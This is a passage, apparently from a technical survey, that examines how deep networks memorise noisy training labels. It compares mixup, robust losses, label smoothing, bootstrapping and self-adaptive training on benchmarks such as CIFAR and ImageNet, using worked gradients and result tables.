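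Mixup makes memorisation harder but not impossible. Becker and colleagues applied their test with random labels to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 with mixup. Stronger mixup made the random labels harder to recover from the network's features, but the network still memorised a substantial share of the images when most blends were nearly even.

### Losses that react less to contradicted labels

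Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the labels to which the network assigns the lowest probability. If the labelled class has probability p, the loss −log p has a slope of −1/p, so a label with p = 0.01 has a weight of 100 and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of 1.1. Multiplying the slope by the softmax derivative, p(1 − p), gives the gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit, −(1 − p), as before.

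Cross-entropy pulls hardest towards labels to which the network gives a small probability p. Early in training, this helps the network learn quickly from correct labels that it does not yet predict. After early learning, many of the labels with a small p are wrong, and cross-entropy still pulls hardest towards them.

Mean absolute error avoids this. It adds up the absolute differences between the prediction and the label, which gives 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. The factor of 2 only changes the step size, so it can be dropped, leaving a loss of 1 − p. The slope of this loss with respect to p is −1 for every example. Its gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit is −p(1 − p), which approaches zero when the network is confident that the label is wrong.

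The loss also has a useful property under symmetric noise. For any prediction, the losses for all C possible labels add up to C − 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. Let L be the loss for the true label, and suppose that a share η of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. The average loss is then

(1 − η)L + η(C − 1 − L)/(C − 1) = (1 − ηC/(C − 1))L + η

With ten classes and η = 0.4, this is 0.56L + 0.4. The noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, so the same predictions minimise the average loss as with clean labels. This holds only for the average over all possible noisy labels, so on a finite training set a network can still lower the loss by memorising wrong labels.

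Training with mean absolute error is slow because the loss also gives little weight to correct labels that the network has not learned yet. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01. If gradient descent changed only the logit of the labelled class, in small steps, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 19 times as long with mean absolute error as with cross-entropy. With ten classes, starting from 0.1, it would take about four times as long.

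Generalised cross-entropy lies between the two losses. It is

(1 − p^q)/q

with q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes −log p, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the logit is −p^q(1 − p), so q controls how much less the loss reacts to an unlikely label. The table shows the size of this gradient.

| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
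|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Cross-entropy pulls about ten times as hard towards a wrong label that the network gives a probability of 0.01 as towards a correct one that it gives 0.9. With q = 0.7, the pull towards the wrong label is less than half as strong as the pull towards the correct one, but raising a label's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about seven times as long as with cross-entropy.

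A truncated version makes the loss constant when p is below a threshold, so the most unlikely labels have no effect on training. This also removes the effect of correct labels that the network has not learned.

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term to ordinary cross-entropy, with the prediction and the label swapped. This term contains the logarithm of zero, which the method replaces with a fixed negative number. The term then becomes a multiple of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label, so the full loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and mean absolute error. The cross-entropy part still pulls the network strongly towards labels to which it assigns a low probability.

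Robust losses delay memorisation but do not reliably prevent it. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* trained networks on MNIST with symmetric noise that excluded the true label. At the end of training, generalised cross-entropy scored 66.6% and ordinary cross-entropy 34.2%. When accuracy on a noisy validation set determined when to stop training, they scored 92.4% and 88.4%. Stopping in time mattered much more than the choice of loss, but generalised cross-entropy still added four points.

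In the same experiments, generalised cross-entropy learned extremely slowly on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With noise that depended on both the class and the image, it reached only 15.1% accuracy by the end of training, compared with 91.5% for ordinary cross-entropy. A robust loss can therefore lower accuracy far more than the noise does, so a developer should compare it with cross-entropy on validation data before relying on it.

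### The dispute over label smoothing

Label smoothing moves a share r of each target from the given label to a uniform distribution over all K classes:

target = (1 − r) × label + r/K

With ten classes and r = 0.1, label smoothing gives the labelled class a target probability of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. Developers commonly use smoothing to keep networks from becoming overconfident, because pushing a probability all the way to 1 no longer lowers the loss.

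It is not obvious that label smoothing should help with wrong labels, because the smoothed target is exactly the average label that would result from redrawing each label at random with probability r. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that smoothing is equivalent to adding symmetric noise, but finds that it can compete with loss correction, a family of methods that use the transition matrix T to adjust the loss for the expected errors. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), Lukasik and colleagues attribute this partly to a regularising effect that shrinks the weights. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) also reports benefits under label noise and derives an optimal amount of smoothing.

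Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that at high noise rates the optimal amount is negative. Their result follows from counting how much smoothing the noise itself provides. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. On average, this has the same effect as smoothing the true labels by

s = εK/(K − 1)

Adding smoothing of strength r leaves a weight of (1 − r)(1 − s) on the true label, beyond what the uniform part contributes. If the best strength for clean labels is r*, the developer should choose r so that (1 − r)(1 − s) = 1 − r*, or

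r = 1 − (1 − r*)/(1 − s)

Positive smoothing is therefore best only when s is smaller than r*. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, s is 0.44. If no smoothing is best for clean labels, r should be −0.8, which gives the labelled class a target of 1.72 and every other class −0.08. Under symmetric noise, backward loss correction, which multiplies the labels by the inverse of T, gives the same target.

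Negative targets make training unstable, because the loss can fall without limit as the probabilities of the other classes approach zero. On one small dataset, Wei and colleagues recorded an average loss of about −62,000. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training with negative smoothing often got stuck in poor solutions, so they also tried starting from a network already trained for a while with cross-entropy, and reported the better of the two results. Some of the accuracy may come from early learning during the cross-entropy training.

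The table gives some of their test accuracies in per cent for symmetric noise in which every changed label was wrong.

| Dataset and noise | r = 0.4 | r = 0 | r = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 81.5 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 74.2 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 54.3 | 48.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 41.6 | 38.1 | 46.4 |

Ordinary smoothing beat no smoothing in four of these five cases, which supports Lukasik and colleagues. Negative smoothing did better in all five, as Wei and colleagues predicted for high noise. The order changed with 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, where ordinary smoothing at r = 0.4 reached 90.5% accuracy, negative smoothing at r = −4 reached 89.6%, and no smoothing reached 88.3%.

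The calculation of the optimal r uses average targets, so it doesn't account for a network memorising a fixed set of labels. Ordinary smoothing hardly changes the pull of a single wrong label. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that class's logit is −0.99 without smoothing and −0.90 with r = 0.1. The wrong class also keeps the highest probability in the target, so a network that matches the target has still memorised the error. Smoothing may therefore improve test accuracy at the best epoch without preventing it from falling by the last epoch.

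### How the tools compare on CIFAR

*Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) compared many methods using ResNet-34 and symmetric noise in which the new label could equal the true one. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the tools described here.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, stopped early | 81.82 | 60.99 | 48.60 | 17.28 |
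| Label smoothing | 71.59 | 28.19 | 53.84 | 9.74 |
| Mixup | 89.46 | 66.32 | 58.12 | 18.77 |
| Truncated generalised cross-entropy | 87.62 | 67.92 | 62.64 | 29.60 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.74 | 46.28 | 66.41 | 26.41 |

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, only the cross-entropy baseline is labelled "early stopping". They reran label smoothing, mixup and symmetric cross-entropy with the official code, and took the figures for truncated generalised cross-entropy from the work that introduced it. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, that work appears not to have used early stopping.

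The label smoothing figures almost certainly come from the end of training. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, smoothing scored 28.2%, close to the 26.1% that Li, Socher and Hoi reported for standard training over its last ten epochs. Wei and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached during training, which was 83.8% for label smoothing at 40% noise, although their noise contained more wrong labels. The table therefore suggests that smoothing offers little protection against memorisation in a long run, but it doesn't show that smoothing is worse than cross-entropy when both stop early.

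Mixup and truncated generalised cross-entropy beat the early-stopped baseline in all four columns. Mixup leads on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, but the truncated loss does much better on CIFAR-100, especially at 80%. At that noise level, ignoring the labels the network finds least likely seems to help more than blending them with others.

Yuan and colleagues provide a fairer test of whether a robust loss adds anything to early stopping, because they used Label Wave to stop every method. One of the methods was Taylor cross-entropy, which writes −log p as the series

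(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

and keeps only the first few terms. One term gives mean absolute error, and more terms bring the loss closer to cross-entropy. With t terms, the weight of a label can never exceed t, whereas the weight 1/p in cross-entropy has no limit. At 40% symmetric noise, Taylor cross-entropy raised test accuracy from 81.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 57.6% on CIFAR-100. Negative label smoothing reached 83.5% and 58.1%. Changing the loss therefore improved the network even when training stopped before most of the memorisation.

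### Penalising memorisation directly

Most regularisers reduce memorisation as a side effect. The penalty that Becker and colleagues tried on networks trained with correct labels targets it directly. Let u be the probability that the added layer, which learns to predict each image's random label, gives to that label. The rest of the network receives the penalty

−λ log(1 − u)

This term is close to zero when u is small and reaches 2.3λ at u = 0.9. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, so it would reward memorisation.) Training adjusts the added layer to raise u and the rest of the network to lower it, so the network's final features must lose details that identify individual images.

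Becker and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. With 1,000 classes, nearly all of these labels were wrong. As the penalty grew, the network fitted fewer of the random labels, while its accuracy on the correctly labelled training images remained high. Test accuracy improved substantially and peaked at λ = 100,000, ten times the value that worked best without added noise.

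With the same network and noise, older regularisers such as label smoothing, dropout and weight decay improved test accuracy about as much once their strength was right. Strong weight decay reduced the fit to the noisy labels almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues' finding that Inception could fit random labels despite weight decay therefore does not hold for every network and penalty strength.

The new penalty is more useful for studying where memorisation happens. Without added label noise, applying it to the last of the transformer's 12 layers moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers. Applying it to all 12 layers suppressed memorisation throughout the network but did not improve test accuracy. In another test, Becker and colleagues drew new random labels in every epoch, so the added layer had nothing to learn. The improvement disappeared, which suggests that it had come from reduced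 memorisation rather than another effect of the penalty.

Results were less encouraging when Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to a text classifier, the language model RoBERTa, on a question-and-answer dataset without added noise. The penalty reduced memorisation in all layers but did not raise test accuracy.

They also found that the penalty can prevent a network from learning rare classes. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images, a network trained with a strong penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. A correct label on an unusual image is hard to tell from a wrong label, because in both cases few similar images have the same label. Any method that suppresses memorisation without checking which labels are wrong may also keep the network from learning some correct ones.

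## Mixing the given label with the model's current prediction

After early learning, a network predicts the true class for many mislabelled images, so a prediction that contradicts a label is some evidence that the label is wrong. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) proposed training on a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction, a method called bootstrapping. When every image gets the same mixture, bootstrapping barely improves on standard training. It can work much better with a separate mixture for each image, but this requires a way to tell which labels to distrust.

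### Soft and hard mixing

Let y be the given label, p the network's current prediction and β the weight on the label. The method has two versions:

soft target = βy + (1 − β)p

hard target = βy + (1 − β)z

where z puts all the probability on the class that the network currently finds most likely. The training software recalculates the target each time it processes the image, and minimises the usual cross-entropy:

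L = −Σₖ targetₖ log pₖ

(The published formulas lack the minus sign.)

The soft version does very little if the software treats the target as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The gradient with respect to the logits is then the prediction minus the target, as before:

p − βy − (1 − β)p = β(p − y)

Soft mixing multiplies the ordinary gradient by β. With β = 0.8, this amounts to lowering the learning rate by 20%, for both correct and wrong labels.

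The software can instead let gradients flow through the prediction inside the target. The loss then splits into two parts:

L = −β Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + (1 − β) H(p), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. The second part therefore lowers the loss when the network is confident, whichever class it predicts. Reed and colleagues describe soft mixing as equivalent to a penalty on entropy, but this is true only if gradients flow through the prediction.

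Suppose there are three classes, the network predicts p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and an image of the first class has the label of the second. With β = 0.8, the gradients with respect to the three logits are:

| Method | True class | Given label | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Soft, target constant | 0.56 | −0.64 | 0.08 |
| Soft, gradients through the prediction | 0.50 | −0.61 | 0.11 |
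| Hard | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |

In every row, a gradient descent step lowers the logit of the true class and raises that of the wrong label. Mixing only makes the step smaller. The differences between the versions shrink as the network becomes more confident. At p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), all three raise the wrong label's logit about 0.8 times as much as standard training does.

One advantage of hard mixing over the constant soft target is that an image loses influence only when its label differs from the network's top class. When the two match, the hard target is simply the label. As with the robust losses, reducing the influence of labels the network contradicts also slows the learning of correct labels early in training.

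### Why a fixed mixture still allows memorisation

The hard target in the example is (0.2, 0.8, 0). A network that fits this target exactly gives the wrong label a probability of 0.8 and so predicts the wrong class. The same happens for any β above one half, because the given label then has the largest share of the target.

The network does not have to get that far, because z switches to the wrong label as soon as that label becomes the network's top class. The target then becomes (0, 1, 0), and from then on the network trains on the wrong label at full strength.

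Soft mixing has the same end point. If the target is treated as a constant, the gradient β(p − y) is zero only when the prediction equals the given label. With the entropy penalty, both parts of the loss reach zero when the network assigns all the probability to the wrong label. The penalty can keep a prediction at the true class, but with two classes this happens only if β is below about 0.22.

A hard target with β below one half gives the most weight to the true class for a mislabelled image that the network already classifies correctly. But it also reinforces the network's mistakes. An untrained network with ten classes agrees with the labels for about 10% of images, so for the other 90% the target would favour an arbitrary class over the given label.

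Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning*, tried values of β from 1.0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, both asymmetric and symmetric (where a new label never equalled the true one). The constant soft target had little effect at any β. Hard mixing and the entropy version did well only in a narrow range, and their accuracy was fragile when β was small. Wu and colleagues explain that the method needs enough weight on the labels to learn the pattern at the beginning and enough weight on the predictions to resist wrong labels later. Their remedy uses the predictions from the previous epoch, so the target changes more slowly than the network.

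### The original experiments

Reed and colleagues tested bootstrapping on MNIST by changing each training image's label, with some probability, according to a fixed random permutation of the ten labels. Mislabelled images of the same digit therefore all got the same wrong label, and any digit that the permutation mapped to itself kept its correct label. The researchers started the bootstrapped networks from one already trained in the standard way. The best β, the weight on the given label, was 0.8 for hard mixing and 0.95 for soft mixing.

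Training on the permuted labels with hard mixing gave much higher accuracy than standard training, while soft mixing gave only slightly higher accuracy overall. Hard mixing nearly matched a more elaborate method from the same work that learns how often each class receives each label and requires the network to reconstruct the input from its predicted class.

The Toronto Faces Database has 4,178 faces, each labelled with one of seven emotions. Its label noise is natural, since people often disagree about what a face expresses. Standard training reached 85.3% accuracy, hard mixing 86.8% and soft mixing 85.6%. The 0.3-point gain from soft mixing is weak evidence that it helps, because the test labels are presumably as subjective as the training labels and the results table omits variation between runs.

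The largest gain came in a task where the error was missing labels. The network had to find people in photographs, but many of the people were unlabelled, and standard training penalised the network for detecting them. Average precision, a score that rewards finding people without false alarms, rose from 30.9% to 44.6% with hard mixing and 43.6% with soft mixing. A smaller learning rate is unlikely to explain soft mixing's gain of almost 13 points, so the soft version probably did let gradients flow through the prediction here. Leaving the network's four most confident detections out of the loss worked about as well, at 44.1%.

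### Later tests on CIFAR

Liu and colleagues retested bootstrapping on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, using five random draws of symmetric noise in which a replacement label could equal the true one. At a noise rate of 40%, bootstrapping reached 82.23% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 81.88%. At 80%, they reached 54.12% and 53.82%, with standard deviations above one point. Liu and colleagues took the cross-entropy results from earlier work, which makes such small differences even harder to interpret. Bootstrapping's advantage over cross-entropy was somewhat larger on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, at between 0.7 and 2.9 points.

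These accuracies are far above what standard training usually reaches by its last epoch, so they probably come from near the best epoch and are weak evidence about memorisation later in training. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) reported CIFAR-10 accuracy at both the best and last epochs, again with new labels that could equal the true ones. At 80% noise, accuracy with cross-entropy fell from 67.8% at the best epoch to 25.3% at the last. Using a fixed mixture did almost nothing to prevent memorisation, as accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 25.7% with hard mixing (β = 0.8) and from 67.8% to 24.8% with soft mixing (β = 0.95).

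*ProSelfLC* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) reported a much better result for soft mixing. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, where every changed label was wrong, soft mixing finished at 61.1% accuracy and cross-entropy at 47.6%. The two methods were close at their best epochs, with 63.7% and 63.0%, so most of the gain came from less memorisation.

Two changes probably account for this. Wang and colleagues tried putting up to half the weight on the prediction, and they sharpened the prediction before mixing it in by dividing the logits by a temperature T below 1. With T = 0.5, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). Sharpening moves the soft target towards the hard one, and the gradient is no longer just a scaled-down copy of the ordinary one. In one of their comparisons, which used a smaller network, cross-entropy finished at 60.5%, soft mixing without sharpening at 61.9%, and soft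 mixing with sharpening at 64.4%.

### A separate weight for each image

A fixed β must be high enough for the network to learn from correct labels, so it gives wrong labels too much weight. Arazo and colleagues avoid this by estimating how likely each image's label is to be wrong. After every epoch, they calculate the cross-entropy loss of each training image and model the losses as a mixture of two overlapping distributions, one of low losses and one of high losses. They then weight the network's prediction for each image by the estimated probability that the image belongs to the high-loss group. This method needs no labels known to be correct, but it relies on wrong labels having higher losses, which stops being true once the network has memorised them.

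Suppose this gives the mislabelled image from the earlier example a weight of 0.9 on its prediction, so β is 0.1. The hard target is then (0.9, 0.1, 0). The gradient is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so training now raises the logit of the true class. With a constant soft target, the gradient is (0.07, −0.08, 0.01), so training still raises the logit of the wrong label, though slightly.

The results on CIFAR-10 show a similar difference between the two versions (test accuracy in per cent):

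| Method | 50% noise, best | 50% noise, last | 80% noise, best | 80% noise, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.8 | 55.9 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
| Hard, fixed weight | 84.8 | 56.4 | 68.0 | 25.7 |
| Soft, weight per image | 84.8 | 57.0 | 67.8 | 27.8 |
| Hard, weight per image | 84.8 | 65.0 | 71.7 | 64.2 |

Hard mixing with separate weights prevented most of the collapse at 80% noise, but at 50% noise its accuracy still fell almost 20 points after the best epoch. Arazo and colleagues then added mixup and a penalty that discourages the network from assigning every image to the same class. With these additions, accuracy at the last epoch was 91.9% with 50% noise and 86.6% with 80%.

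It failed at 90% noise, where accuracy peaked at 40.8% and ended at 9.9%, which is chance level. The method was also sensitive to how the noise was generated. At 80% noise, it scored only 46.3% when the true label was excluded from the random draw, although the exclusion raises the share of wrong labels only from 72% to 80%. If early predictions are poor, a method that gives them most of the weight gets little correction from the given labels.

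Wang and colleagues set the weight on the prediction by multiplying two quantities, without estimating whether the label is wrong. The first rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 at the start of training to near 1 at the end, and the second measures how confident the prediction is. Late in training, an image labelled as the third class with a prediction of (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) might get a weight of 0.8. The mixed target is then (0.76, 0.008, 0.232), which gives the predicted class a higher probability than the labelled one.

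The earlier algebra still applies to this mixed target, even though it looks like a corrected label. If the software treats the target as a constant and does not sharpen the prediction, the gradient is 0.2(p − y), so training still moves the prediction towards the given label, and the target moves with it. In that form, the method only reduces the influence of labels that the network confidently contradicts, much as a robust loss does. Sharpening the prediction can make the target pull it away from the given label instead.

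With sharpening, the method finished training at 68.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, its highest at any epoch. However, Wang and colleagues chose its settings using correct labels for 20% of the training images, which a developer without clean data could not do.

### Learning the weights from clean images

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise*, use a small set of correctly labelled images to choose the weights during training. Their method, L2B, gives each image two weights, a for its given label and b for the network's top class:

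L = a × (cross-entropy with the label) + b × (cross-entropy with the top class)

If a + b = 1, this is ordinary hard bootstrapping, because cross-entropy is linear in the target. L2B lets the sum vary, so it can also reduce the influence of an image whose label and prediction both seem unhelpful. For each batch, it sets the weights as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of each image's two losses separately.
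2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a batch of clean validation images.
3. Give each training loss a weight proportional to how well its gradient lines up with the validation gradient, or zero if they point in opposing directions.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 over the whole batch, then update the network.

A label therefore counts only if training on it would also lower the loss on the clean images. On CIFAR, Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 clean images, which is ten per class for CIFAR-100. They compared several versions on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, without specifying whether a new label could equal the true one (test accuracy in per cent):

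| Version | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.6 | 49.2 |
| Predictions only (a = 0) | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| Labels only (b = 0) | 63.2 | 57.5 |
| Both, with a + b = 1 | 64.8 | 59.1 |
| Both, with a free sum | 71.8 | 67.3 |

Training on predictions alone was worse than ignoring the noise, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, in which the network reinforces its early mistakes. Adding predictions to reweighted labels gained less than two points when the weights had to sum to 1, and about nine or ten when they did not. Most of L2B's advantage over ordinary bootstrapping therefore depends on being able to reduce an image's total weight.

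Cross-entropy did not use the clean images, so it is not a fair baseline. A better comparison is a loss correction method that estimates the transition matrix from the same kind of clean set. It reached 62.1% at 40% noise, about five points below L2B.

L2B also did well on natural errors. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and about 38% of the labels are wrong. L2B reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the best competing method, but it used the dataset's clean validation set of more than 14,000 images. The method of Arazo and colleagues, which needs no clean labels, reached just over 71%, about two points above their cross-entropy baseline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that L2B could use training images with predicted labels instead of clean ones, but they did not test this, and the predicted labels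 could contain the same errors that the weights are meant to correct.

### When the label and the prediction are both wrong

Weighting the label and the prediction separately can also help without clean data. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) criticise most methods for using one score per image, so that lowering trust in the label automatically raises trust in the prediction. The network learned from the same noisy labels, so the label and the prediction can both be wrong.

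CIFAR-100N is a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of which are wrong. Among the images whose labels looked most reliable, the model's prediction matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct for only 74.7%. When the label and the prediction are the same wrong class, mixing them gives that class whatever the weights. Separate weights for the label and the prediction can help only when the label looks wrong and the prediction looks doubtful too.

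Fan and Li score the label using its loss, the agreement between two networks, and how much the image's similarity to other images changes from layer to layer. They score the prediction by its confidence. The weight on the prediction is its own score multiplied by one minus the label's score. If the label scores 0.1 and the prediction 0.3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.27, so the image's total weight is 0.37. If they used only the label's score, the prediction's weight would be one minus that score, or 0.9.

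Adding this to four existing methods raised their average accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.2 points across ten settings with artificial noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original methods' figures came from earlier publications, so differences in set-up may account for some of this gain. On human labels, the three methods tested gained between 0.5 and 0.6 points. Confidence is a weak check on whether a prediction is correct. Among the CIFAR-100N images with apparently reliable labels, 19.2% had predictions that were both confident and wrong.

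## Running averages of past predictions as targets

A network's current prediction is an unstable target, because it varies with every random crop of the image and soon comes to match a wrong label. A running average of past predictions changes more slowly, so it can still favour the true class after the current prediction has begun to move towards the wrong one.

Two methods from 2020 use a running average of the network's past predictions. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces the given label with this average. Early-learning regularisation keeps the label but adds a term to the loss that counteracts the label's influence. Both methods greatly reduce memorisation under symmetric noise, but a running average does not help if the given label keeps its full influence on training and nothing strong enough opposes it.

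### Letting the average replace the label

Huang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-34 in the standard way on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the training labels redrawn from all ten classes. Some redrawn labels matched the true class, so about 36% of the labels were wrong. (Huang and colleagues put the share of correct labels at 60%, because they count every redrawn label as corrupted.) The share of training images for which the network predicted the true class peaked at about 80%, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Replacing every label with the network's prediction at the peak would have cut the share of wrong labels from 36% to 20%.

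A fixed mixture of label and prediction cannot make full use of this, because the given label always keeps its share of the target. Self-adaptive training removes this limit by storing a target for each image and changing it a little in every epoch:

1. Set each image's target t to its given label.
2. Leave the targets unchanged for the first 60 epochs, which amounts to standard training.
3. From then on, each time the network makes a prediction p for an image, replace t with 0.9t + 0.1p.
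4. Give the image a weight w equal to the largest entry of t.
5. Update the network to lower the weighted cross-entropy, L = −(1/Σᵢwᵢ) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₖ tᵢₖ log pᵢₖ.

This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires storing one probability per class for every training image, which is about 4.5 GB for ImageNet.

Suppose the network keeps predicting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for an image of the first class that has the label of the second. The target then changes as follows:

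| Updates | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.07, 0.92, 0.01) | 0.92 |
| 5 | (0.29, 0.67, 0.04) | 0.67 |
| 10 | (0.46, 0.48, 0.07) | 0.48 |
| 11 | (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) | 0.48 |
| 30 | (0.67, 0.23, 0.10) | 0.67 |

At the eleventh update, the true class overtakes the given label in the target. The image's weight is lowest around this point, when the target is least certain, and rises again as the target shifts further towards the true class.

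The switch is less decisive than it looks. After k updates, the target is p + 0.9ᵏ(y − p), where y is the given label, so the gradient with respect to the logits is

p − t = 0.9ᵏ(p − y)

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a shrinking factor. As long as the prediction stays constant, the target only weakens the pull of the wrong label and never pulls the prediction towards the true class. Even over unlimited epochs, the wrong label's pull adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9 epochs of standard training, before counting the lower weights.

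If the prediction moves away from the true class, the target pulls it back. For example, when the target is (0.67, 0.23, 0.10) and the prediction drops to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the gradient is (−0.17, 0.17, 0), which pushes the prediction back toward the true class. A wrong label that the network has memorised by epoch 60 tends to stay memorised, because the prediction and the target then agree on the wrong class.

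In a longer version of the work, Huang and colleagues analysed a linear model trained with squared error, whose targets change after every gradient step. Consider one of the independent error patterns described earlier, with singular value s, and let u be the step size times s². Standard training multiplies the error in that pattern by 1 − u at each step. When the targets keep a share α of their old value, each step multiplies the gap between prediction and target by

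α(1 − u)

Huang and colleagues proved that the gap between the model's predictions and its targets shrinks to zero if the step size is not too large, but the two could still agree on a wrong class.

Summing the same formula over all steps gives the share of each pattern that the model fits before the gap closes, which is u / (1 − α(1 − u)). In the earlier example, u was 0.5 for an error shared by a whole cluster and 0.005 for an error on a single example. With α = 0.9, the model fits 91% of the shared pattern but only 5% of the individual one, however long training continues. Standard training eventually fits both completely. A deep network takes hundreds of gradient steps between two updates of the same target, so it would fit more than 5% of the individual errors, but it should still fit a much larger share of the shared patterns.

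### How well self-adaptive training works

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 with self-adaptive training reached 92.64% test accuracy at 40% noise and 78.58% at 80%. Cross-entropy with early stopping had reached 81.82% and 60.99%. The new labels could again equal the true ones. Huang and colleagues also removed each component in turn (test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs for the full method):

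| Version | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.64 | 78.58 | 71.38 | 38.72 |
| Without weights | 92.49 | 78.10 | 69.52 | 36.78 |
| Without running average | 72.00 | 28.17 | 50.93 | 11.57 |

The running average provides nearly all of the gain. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise is about the same as at the last epoch of standard training. The weights improve accuracy by up to two points on CIFAR-100 and very little on CIFAR-10. Replacing cross-entropy with symmetric cross-entropy added between 0.3 and 1.4 points, so a robust loss still helps a little when the targets are better than the labels.

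The targets also became much more accurate than the labels. With 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, the target's most probable class was the true class for 94.6% of the training images. On ImageNet, where about 60% of the labels were correct, the figure was 81.1%.

Test accuracy improved less on ImageNet. At 40% noise, self-adaptive training raised ResNet-50 from 69.5% to 71.5%, and Huang and colleagues later reported a rise from 70.2% to 73.5% for the larger ResNet-101. The noise had reduced accuracy under standard training by only seven or eight points in these runs, so there was less damage to prevent. With the original labels, the gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points.

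The method's two main settings are the share of the old target it keeps and the epoch at which it starts updating. The table shows the effect of the first setting on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. The middle column gives the update at which the top class would change in the example above.

| Share kept | Top class changes at update | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 90.17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 91.91 |
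| 0.9 | 11 | 92.64 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 92.54 |
| 0.99 | 110 | 84.38 |

With a weight of 0.99 on the previous target, the running average would not favour the true class until epoch 170 of 200, which leaves the network plenty of time to memorise the wrong label. With a weight of 0.6, the target follows the latest predictions closely, including their random variation.

Starting the updates too early or too late lowers accuracy. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.58% when the updates started after epoch 20 and 88.83% when they started after epoch 100. A late start gives the network time to memorise wrong labels. An early start builds the targets from poor predictions, and the labels then fade quickly from the targets, so the network learns little more from them. An early start did more harm at 80% noise, where starting after epoch 40 instead of 60 lowered accuracy from 78.58% to 68.27%.

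A ten-point drop is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' description of the method as insensitive to its settings, and one conference reviewer made a similar objection. Starting after epoch 80 instead of 60 made no difference on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, but it lowered accuracy by four points on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise.

The longer version explains that the best start is near the epoch at which memorisation begins, and that Huang and colleagues chose epoch 60 by looking at the training curves. A developer could find this point with a noisy validation set if the noise is symmetric, but it depends on the training recipe. When Huang and colleagues trained without data augmentation, they moved the start to epoch 25 and reduced the share kept to 0.7.

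### Network size and the missing peak

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels randomly corrupted, to look for the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold. Standard training produced the peak, but with self-adaptive training, test error kept falling as the networks got wider. Only the targets differed between the two methods, which supports the view that the peak comes from fitting wrong labels.

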